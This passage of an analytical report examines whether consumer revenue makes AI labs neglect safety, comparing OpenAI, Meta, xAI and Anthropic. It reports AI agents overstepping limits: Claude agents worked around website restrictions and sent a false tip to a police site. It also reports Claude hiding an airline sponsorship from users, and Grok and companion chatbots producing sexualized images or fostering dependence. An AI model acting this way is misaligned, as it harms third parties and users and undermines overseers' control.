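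Brockman also wrote in the memo that OpenAI should accept the pressures of running a disciplined business but resist those that "get in the way of the mission", according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*. An employee who wanted more time for testing could quote that sentence to a manager. But it's unclear from the reported passages who decides when a pressure gets in the way, whereas the instruction to consider revenue applies to every project from the start.

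### The cost of a six-week delay

A company that discounts future revenue treats a dollar next year as worth less than a dollar today. OpenAI's discount rate isn't public, so assume it is 20% a year. The present value of revenue R that arrives after t years is then:

present value = R / 1.20^t

If a safety problem delays all $1 billion of a new product's revenue by six weeks (t = 6/52), that revenue is worth about $979 million, so the delay costs $21 million, or about 2%.

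The cost of a delay rises quickly if customers switch to a rival instead of waiting. The table uses invented figures for the share of revenue the company permanently loses this way.

| Effect of the delay | Cost in present value |
| --- | --- |
| All the revenue arrives six weeks later | $21 million |
| The same, and 5% of the revenue goes to a rival | $70 million |
| The same, and 20% of the revenue goes to a rival | $217 million |

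A delay can be expensive even without a rival. If the company plans to replace the product after 26 weeks and doesn't move that date, a six-week delay removes six weeks of sales, or about $230 million if sales are steady. Some customers would keep paying for the previous model, so the actual loss would be smaller.

Discounting alone therefore gives OpenAI little reason to refuse a six-week safety delay. The delay would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of losing $1 billion, in today's money, by just over two percentage points. If a fifth of the revenue would go to a rival, the reduction would have to be about 22 points. How managers treat a request for more testing may depend much more on what they think competitors will do than on the discount rate. This supports the competition explanation, though consumer revenue could increase the fear of losing customers to rivals if ChatGPT subscribers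 switch more readily than businesses with long contracts.

The calculation can also leave out much of the harm that a delay would prevent. Revenue is measured before costs, so a settlement like Meta's $12 billion agreement with the states would not reduce time-discounted revenue unless the publicity also drove customers away. Lost revenue also counts for less the later it comes. Harm to a teenager can easily take five years to reach court, and at a 20% discount rate, $1 billion of revenue lost five years from now counts as only about $402 million today.

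In a catastrophe, the gap between a lab's own losses and the total damage is far larger, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage. If a lab counts only its own potential losses, a delay can look too expensive even when it would cost everyone else little.

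## Meta AI and Grok: chatbots from social media companies

Meta's chatbots run inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. xAI's chatbot, Grok, runs in its own app and inside X (formerly Twitter), which Elon Musk bought in 2022. If making money from engagement makes a lab careless about harm to users, the effect should be clearest at these two companies, because their social networks already made money from users' attention. Both companies released chatbot features that their own safety staff had warned about, but there is direct evidence only at xAI that managers were trying to raise a usage figure at the time.

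### Meta's written rules

In August 2025 Reuters revealed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of rules on which answers Meta's staff and contractors should accept when building and training its chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Global News' reprint of the Reuters article. They permitted affectionate praise of an eight-year-old's looks but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

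Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta had considered romantic conversations with children and written down what it would accept, whereas OpenAI released the flattering ChatGPT update partly because it had no test for flattery.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and, after Reuters asked about it, deleted the passages on flirting and romance with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta's staff had been arguing about romantic chatbots for teenagers since early 2024, which makes it less likely that reviewers simply overlooked the passages in the 200-page document.

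The public doesn't know how long the rules were in force. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) demanded every version of the document on behalf of a US Senate subcommittee and said the subcommittee would find out who had approved the policies. In *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, another senator, Markey, complained that Meta had changed the policies only because of the publicity. He had already written to Mark Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023.

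### What Meta's staff wrote about Zuckerberg's decisions

Some of the argument inside Meta became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit in which New Mexico's attorney general accused the company of exposing children to sexual exploitation. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters article by Jeff Horwitz reprinted by DZRH News, describes the internal emails and messages.

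In January 2024, as Meta prepared to release its AI companions, its head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed, and Zuckerberg apparently did too. According to a message from February, he wanted to block such characters and keep explicit conversations away from at least younger teenagers.

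On other points, Zuckerberg wanted looser rules than his staff did. According to a summary of a February 20 meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to explain its approach through "general principles of choice and non-censorship". In March, employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots and that colleagues were building romantic chatbots that under-18s could use. One said staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that generative AI managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

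Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing, and the state chose which ones to quote. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg asking for limits.

Anna Stepanov's 2020 memo at Facebook tied Zuckerberg's decision to engagement, but according to the reported chatbot messages, his reason for the chatbot decisions was freedom of choice. That explains why he wanted to let adults have racier conversations. It doesn't explain the decision on parental controls very well, because an optional switch would have given parents more choice. The published excerpts don't show whether he feared losing teenage users, just wanted to launch without building another feature, or had some other reason.

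Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked in an email whether Meta wanted to be known for that and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash". This was the argument that consumer companies protect users to keep their trust, and it did not prevail inside Meta. The backlash he predicted came only after journalists had tested the chatbots and obtained the rules.

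### Later limits on teenagers' use

Meta responded to the August 2025 report by having its chatbots avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and discussions of self-harm, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). In January 2026, weeks before the New Mexico trial, it removed teenagers' access to AI characters until it had built a new version.

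Teenagers could still use Meta AI, the general assistant. In July Meta said it would alert parents if a teenager's chats suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). In October it brought tools for monitoring and restricting teenagers' activity to the Meta AI app worldwide (MediaPost, *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns*, 2026). Parents can see which topics their children raise but can't read the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). Some of these measures resemble what Meta's staff had requested in early 2024.

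The New Mexico case ended in a $942 million judgment against Meta, including a $375 million penalty and $567 million for young people's mental health. The court also ordered five years of supervised reforms. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) lists reforms such as time limits and a ban on overnight notifications for under-18s, but none that mention chatbots. The lawsuit therefore did more to reveal how Meta made decisions about its companion chatbots than to regulate those chatbots.

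### How conversations with Meta AI feed its advertising

Meta's chatbots were free when it wrote these rules and earned it almost nothing directly. In October 2025 Meta announced that from December 16 it would use what people said to Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they saw on its other apps, which would let it profit from the chatbots indirectly. Someone who had chatted about hiking, for example, might see an ad for boots on Instagram. Meta said it would not base ads on conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, people could avoid it only by not talking to Meta AI.

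ChatGPT's ads earn money mainly from shopping conversations, but Meta can also earn money from casual ones. If a user mentions a hobby to Meta AI, Meta can use that information to sell a more relevant ad days later, in a feed that already carries many ads.

Even so, ad targeting is a poor explanation for the rules on romance. Meta began using chats to target ads nearly two years after it released its companions, and advertisers can learn very little from a romantic conversation with an invented character. The companions would have been more valuable to Meta as a reason for people to open Instagram every evening. That motive is plausible given Facebook's history of ranking posts for engagement, but no published document shows that Meta estimated how many extra visits the companions would bring.

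### Grok's companions and "user active seconds"

There is better evidence of a usage target at xAI. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, Washington Post, February 2026) drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Musk began spending much of his time at xAI in spring 2025, after leaving his government job. Two people said he promoted a new metric in meeting after meeting, called "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking with Grok.

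This metric gives far more weight to heavy users than a count of daily users does. In an invented example, 1,000 people each talk to a chatbot for five minutes a day, a total of 300,000 seconds. If 20 of them become so attached that they talk for four hours a day, the total rises to 582,000 seconds. The team has nearly doubled its main figure by making 2% of users dependent, while the number of daily users hasn't changed. OpenAI's October 2025 goal of 5% more daily users could not reward dependence so directly.

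xAI also changed how it trained Grok. It had told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed the chatbot's output, so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. By summer 2025 it had dropped this precaution, according to two people, and some employees were regularly training Grok on explicit conversations. The company had asked its data team that spring to sign a waiver agreeing to work with such content. Some of the staff took it as a sign that xAI would now produce whatever attracted and kept users.

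That summer xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. The Post obtained the companions' instructions from the source code of Grok's website and verified them. xAI had told Ani to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". It told another companion to bring up a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled. Common Sense Media (2026) found that the app sent push notifications prompting users to continue sexual scenarios, and rewarded regular use with "streaks" and relationship levels that unlocked clothing for the character. It also found that companions gave explicit replies to teenagers' accounts.

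The instructions are stronger evidence than former employees' memories, because they show what xAI designed the companions to do. Someone trying to raise user active seconds might well have written the same instructions, though that doesn't prove xAI wrote them for that purpose.

Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed request for comment, and neither did X.

### The sexualized images of real people

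In December 2025 xAI built Grok's image editing into X, so anyone with an account could ask the chatbot to alter a photo. Many people used it to undress or sexualize women and girls without their consent. One worker had often seen such requests since the spring and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. After the December change, users could find photos of strangers, have Grok alter them, and immediately publish the results, all on the same network.

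X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two people. The teams also knew that X's filters wouldn't stop these images. Platforms usually detect abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones, which wouldn't include an image Grok had just made. Two people said X's safety staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact about their concerns. Three of the senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced in early December that they were leaving.

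The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that Musk once sued, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, about three per second, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. According to a news article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the group found 101 sexualized images of children in a random sample and scaled up. Because that count is small, chance alone could make the true number of images of children about 20% higher or lower. The group also counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualized, so many of the 3 million images would have been legal. Even with these uncertainties, the tool produced sexualized images on an enormous scale.

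xAI said nothing for days. The apology that circulated was one that Grok had generated when a user asked for it, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology* (2026) points out. Musk later said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that if "adversarial hacking" produced something unexpected, the company fixed the bug immediately. His statement about nudity does not address images of children in revealing clothing.

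The company tightened access in stages. On January 9 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers but left it free in the Grok app, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Critics said the company was now charging for abuse. Later that month, X said it would block sexualized edits of real people wherever they were illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The Post found that Americans could still make such edits in the app. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

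### Investigations without decisions

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12, 2026. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that had let some unverified accounts see pornography, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Ofcom has not published findings on the Grok images. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that British law doesn't let Ofcom investigate the standalone Grok service for generating illegal images, so the case covers only X.

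The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December, when an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that Europe should enforce the rules it already had. Those rules require X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of its three reports so far has assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

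*French prosecutors reportedly escalate probe into criminal investigation of Elon Musk* (Davies, 2026) reports that a criminal investigation in France covers the images and several other matters. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse images. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that plaintiffs in other suits say xAI itself is responsible for what Grok makes.

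### The two cases side by side

| | Meta's companions for teenagers | Grok's image editing on X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metric | None in the published documents | "User active seconds" for Grok in general |
| Warning | Safety staff, in writing, from January 2024 | X's safety teams, in meetings and messages |
| Who decided | Zuckerberg, according to employees | Not public, though Musk was pressing for more use |
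| How long it lasted | About two years | A few weeks free to everyone on X, longer in the app |
| What ended it | Press reports, political backlash and a coming trial | Public outcry and investigations, which ended it only in part |

Grok's images caused a scandal within weeks because they appeared in public, often in replies to the victims' own posts. Teenagers' conversations with AI companions are private, so journalists had to go looking for them. Public exposure therefore protects users much better from some harms than from others, as it did with ChatGPT's two flattering versions.

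The scandal also brought Grok users. Average daily downloads rose 72% in the first 19 days of January from the same days in December, and Grok climbed from dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app store into the top ten, which Musk boasted about. People may have downloaded the app out of curiosity and deleted it, and Musk was also promoting a new model at the time. But for at least a few weeks, xAI saw no sign in its download figures that losing the public's trust would drive users away.

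### Speech, money and control

Musk launched Grok in 2023 as an edgier, less "woke" alternative to other chatbots, well before he began promoting user active seconds. His stated views could explain why xAI let users make crude or sexual content. Meta's rules may also have been partly political. The Decoder links the leaked passages to Meta's effort to answer complaints about "woke AI", and a paragraph insulting Black people's intelligence seems unlikely to attract users.

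Grok's companions are designed to act jealous, revive stalled conversations and send notifications when the user has left. Seeking engagement explains these features better than a belief in free expression, which only requires a chatbot to answer what people ask.

Subscription revenue is harder to connect to them, since a flat fee doesn't increase with longer conversations. About 1.9 million people paid for Grok's own plans, out of 117 million monthly users, according to Social Media Today. Another 4.4 million paid for X's premium plans. Subscription revenue from X and Grok together grew by $365 million in 2025, when xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

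User numbers could be worth more to xAI as a way to impress investors. David Evan Harris, who once worked on responsible AI at Meta, told the Post that AI companies were trying to show that their user bases were growing. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in early 2026 and planned to list on the stock market in June. Paris prosecutors suspected that someone had deliberately stirred up the deepfake controversy to "artificially" raise the value of X and xAI before the listing, according to eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*. They have published no proof, and Musk called their search of X's offices a "political attack", according to Free Malaysia Today's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* (2026). Even if the prosecutors are wrong, the need for capital could have encouraged xAI to try to increase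 usage.

SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for possible legal losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images (Zeff and Dave, 2026, *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*). That is more than the year's growth in subscription revenue, though the money also covers other disputes. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX's AI business for $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*. At the full rate, a year's rent is nearly five times xAI's total revenue in 2025. If Grok's limits were loose because xAI depended on consumers, they should now tighten, although either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice.

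The need for capital can't explain Meta's decisions, because its advertising business was already very profitable. Competition could have influenced both companies, since both trailed ChatGPT. Both also have a founder who is hard to overrule. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and SpaceX told investors that Musk would hold about 82.4% of its votes after the listing. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that Musk, testifying against OpenAI in spring 2026, said people building powerful AI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", but acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. Leadership therefore explains the loose limits at both companies at least as well as engagement does, and neither company has had a period under a different leader for comparison.

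Only one part of this evidence concerns catastrophic risk. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team, whose job included stopping people from using Grok to build cyberweapons, had two or three members, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. A young company in a hurry might have neglected this work regardless of who its customers were. After the image scandal, xAI began hiring more safety staff, so public anger over a consumer product led it to spend more on safety. But one of the new jobs was to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children, which would do little to stop someone from building a cyberweapon.

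## Anthropic: a lab that sells mostly to businesses

Anthropic trains frontier models with much the same technology as OpenAI and has similarly large computing bills, but it gets little of its income from individuals. That makes it the nearest thing to a comparison group. If consumer revenue leads a lab to neglect safety, Anthropic should be more careful than OpenAI. It seems to have less reason to keep people chatting, but it has faced much the same pressures as its rivals on catastrophic risk.

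### Who pays Anthropic

极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* takes these figures from the company's prospectus.

| Period | Usage-based fees | Subscriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $3.8 billion (83%) | $0.8 billion (17%) |
| First half of 2026 | $13.1 billion (80%) | $3.2 billion (20%) |

Subscriptions include the Team and Enterprise plans that companies buy, so individual subscribers provide less than a fifth of revenue, though the prospectus doesn't give their exact share. OpenAI earned more from consumers in the second quarter of 2026 than Anthropic earned from all its subscriptions in two quarters. The research firm Emarketer forecasts that 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

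Anthropic used to depend heavily on a few buyers. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its 2025 revenue, or about $550 million, as 程 (2026) reports in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*. Some investors guessed that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which also offer rival labs' models. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10% of revenue, and the top five together provided about 25%. But Anthropic made about 48% of its sales in the first half of 2026 through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023.

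The prospectus gives no number of daily users, monthly users or subscribers. It reports that existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, a figure that leaves out individual subscribers because their fees are fixed. Anthropic may track user numbers without publishing them, but investors evidently didn't need to see them to value the company.

Individuals still matter to Anthropic as a way of reaching their employers. A programmer who likes using Claude at home may persuade a manager to buy it. Anthropic counts the computing cost of free use as a sales and marketing expense, and it warns investors that a competitor with a stronger consumer app could win these people first. So it has some commercial reason to please individual users, though a programmer is more likely to recommend a tool because it writes good code than because it flatters them.

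### Flattery and emotional reliance

Anthropic's researchers built their evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, before the company had released Claude. In October 2023, 18 months before OpenAI's April 2025 update, they published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which found sycophancy in five leading chatbots, including Anthropic's own. It also found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Business customers can't explain this research, because Anthropic began it before it had a product to sell. Its founders' interest in the subject is a better explanation.

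In June 2025 Anthropic also published an analysis of how people use Claude for emotional support. Of about 4.5 million conversations, 2.9% involved support, advice on personal matters or companionship. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. In supportive conversations Claude resisted what the user wanted less than 10% of the time, usually for safety reasons. The analysis covered single conversations, so it couldn't show whether anyone had come to depend on Claude over several months.

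In a study published in January 2026, Anthropic researchers and outside colleagues looked for more serious harm in 1.5 million conversations. In about one in 1,300 (0.08%), Claude's replies had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a persecution fantasy. This rate isn't comparable to OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, because it is a share of conversations, classified by what the chatbot did, while OpenAI's is a share of users, classified by their symptoms.

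In the same study, users rated potentially harmful conversations more favorably than others, so Claude's users, like ChatGPT's, seem to prefer responses that agree with them.

Recent Claude models seem to avoid flattering users fairly well. In the test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, learning about the user barely increased Claude 4.6 Opus's inappropriate agreement. Anthropic's limited dependence on consumers may have made that easier, but nobody has published the internal decisions that would show whether it did.

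### The promise to keep Claude free of ads

On February 4, 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI said it would test ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads. It ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers, and product placements that users hadn't asked for.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward a company for getting people to spend more time and return more often, whereas "The most useful AI interaction might be a short one". It also expected advertising to spread once it became part of revenue targets. Because researchers don't fully understand how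 a model turns its training goals into behavior, Anthropic thought advertising incentives could have unpredictable effects.

Anthropic gained from making this argument that consumer revenue can harm users. It announced the promise alongside a Super Bowl campaign with the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*.

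The promise also cost Anthropic little. On Emarketer's forecast, Claude has about 15% as many US users as ChatGPT. If Anthropic earned as much from ads per user as OpenAI does at its $3 billion annual pace, ads would bring in about $440 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. By making the same promise, OpenAI would give up about 6% of its revenue and much of its hope of earning money from people who don't subscribe. This difference is some of the clearest evidence for the hypothesis about consumer revenue, because a business lab avoided a risk to users at a cost that a consumer lab would find much harder to accept.

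Anthropic said that it would be open about its reasons if it ever needed to "revisit this approach", which leaves it room to change course. It also sells subscriptions, so it still has a reason to want people to renew. However, it has too little computing power to meet demand, and it has changed its usage limits in ways that it admits may have hurt its reputation. Given that shortage, it gains little when subscribers on a flat fee spend more time chatting.

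### What business customers reward

A company that uses Claude to manage its accounts has reason to want a reliable model that admits mistakes. A coding assistant that flatters its user by approving a broken program costs the buyer money, and the buyer can discover the fault by running the program. On this view, protecting users from harm is part of the product that business customers pay for.

There is more evidence that Anthropic's customers reward capability. In *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, Azhar (2026) reports that models six months old or less bring in more than 80% of the company's current revenue. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 but grew by only about 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to several unpopular Claude models and an impressive rival from OpenAI. Customers apparently noticed within months that a competitor had caught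 up.

Business customers also care about price. An AI consultant said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic earned money from that waste, so usage-based fees can also reward excessive use. In late 2026, the Claude Enterprise customers with the heaviest use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent about 20 times as much as those who didn't use it.

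In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that one lab's good practices spread to others in a "Race to the Top", mainly because job candidates ask for them. He says only that "Sometimes there is also a similar dynamic for customers". His account suggests that the labor market has rewarded restraint more than the product market has.

The buyer's interests can also conflict with the user's. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, Claude 4.5 Opus usually hid an airline's sponsorship when it suggested a sponsored alternative to the flight a user had chosen. An airline or travel agency might be satisfied with that. Selling to businesses protects people best when a bad answer also hurts the business.

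### How Anthropic weakened its main safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the safeguards a model needs to what the model can do. The original version, from September 2023, modeled its numbered safety levels on those used in biology laboratories. A model able to give substantial help with a biological weapon, for example, would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to pause training or withhold a model if the model's abilities outpaced the safeguards.

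Anthropic has since loosened several commitments. In October 2024 it extended the maximum gap between rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that this would avoid rushed tests. In May 2025 it narrowed its standard for preventing theft to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to the systems that handled the model. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but Anthropic made the change days before the standard became binding with the release of its first model under the stricter level of protection.

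The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop on its own whenever it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The new policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest requirements became industry recommendations. But the policy also added regular public reports on risk and a published list of safety goals, which could make the company easier to check.

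Anthropic cited competition, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI's safety framework includes a similar exception for when rivals are less careful. Because the two labs have very different customers, this is strong evidence that competition weakens commitments on catastrophic risk independently of consumer revenue.

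In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company was "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing the whole field.

Anthropic's finances add to this pressure. Many of its customers can cut their spending or leave with little notice, but it owes much of its computing bill no matter how much they use. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, the company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend. Those deals could make delaying a release less costly, because these customers would still have to pay the minimum.

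### Agents that worked around restrictions

Businesses increasingly buy agents, which use software and websites to carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent's mistakes can include harmful actions as well as harmful statements. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

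In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune. The site marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These incidents could be the business counterpart of flattery. Training on approval can teach a model to praise a bad idea. Similarly, business customers want an agent that finishes the job, and training that rewards finished jobs could teach a model to treat restrictions as obstacles. This is only a possible explanation, since the actions happened in tests and internal work, and nothing known about them links them to a sales target.

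The actions did little damage, but the tendency to ignore restrictions matters for catastrophic risk because a far more capable agent that had it would be hard to control. Despite having fewer consumers, Anthropic had the same basic problem as OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the same summer.

### The November 2026 delay

On November 30, ten days after completing its stock market offering, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down in three ways:

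- It had delayed pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from raw data, by at least six weeks. Its next model would start in January instead of November.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safeguards could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

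Amodei said the training delay would mainly give staff time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A hundred people would be about 2% of its workforce, but those being moved include senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

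*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outside forecasters expect much smaller effects. The table gives estimates from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

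| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

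The training delay has little effect in the model because Anthropic's other research continues. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it would apply to each new generation, though researchers could meanwhile use the previous generation, which is only slightly worse. All these estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development, so they aren't independent of one another. Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate.

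The number of days by which the training delay postpones new capabilities is also a poor measure of whether it served its purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the benefit could be large even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But outsiders can't yet check how Anthropic is using the time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on post-training anyway.

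The pause in releases may be the more expensive step, since recent models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. Investors did not seem worried, and the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have valued the caution, or concluded that the delay was too short to matter. Either way, the rise is evidence that a newly listed company can announce a safety delay without its share price falling.

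Several critics wanted far more than the 14-day offer. Olle Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that it nearly left him speechless. Days before the stock market debut, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Dave Karpf objects to the arrangement itself, arguing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is winning the race and should not be trusted to regulate it. Amodei himself had written that September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom".

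### Customers or founders

Anthropic is only one company, and its founders were worried about AI risk. Amodei was working on the subject by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. That concern may have led the founders to study sycophancy, refuse advertising and delay a training run. If so, the company might have behaved much the same with a hundred million subscribers. The founders' concern may also have influenced which customers Anthropic has, since founders who distrust engagement are less likely to build a business that needs it.

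Anthropic's similarities to its rivals are more informative than its differences. Its founders cared about catastrophic risk and it had few consumers, but neither was enough to stop it from weakening its commitments and giving some outside testers a week or less.

OpenAI's shift toward business customers is a second test, because Altman remained in charge throughout. The company's treatment of user harm improved as the consumer share of revenue fell. But GPT-5, which brought the largest known reduction in flattery, came out when consumers still provided most of the revenue, and many of the later changes followed lawsuits. OpenAI also introduced ads during the same period.

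The consumer share fell because business sales grew faster, not because consumers paid less, so the decline may not have weakened the incentive much. A manager responsible for ChatGPT's subscribers still has as much to lose from a drop in renewals, however much the company earns from coding tools.
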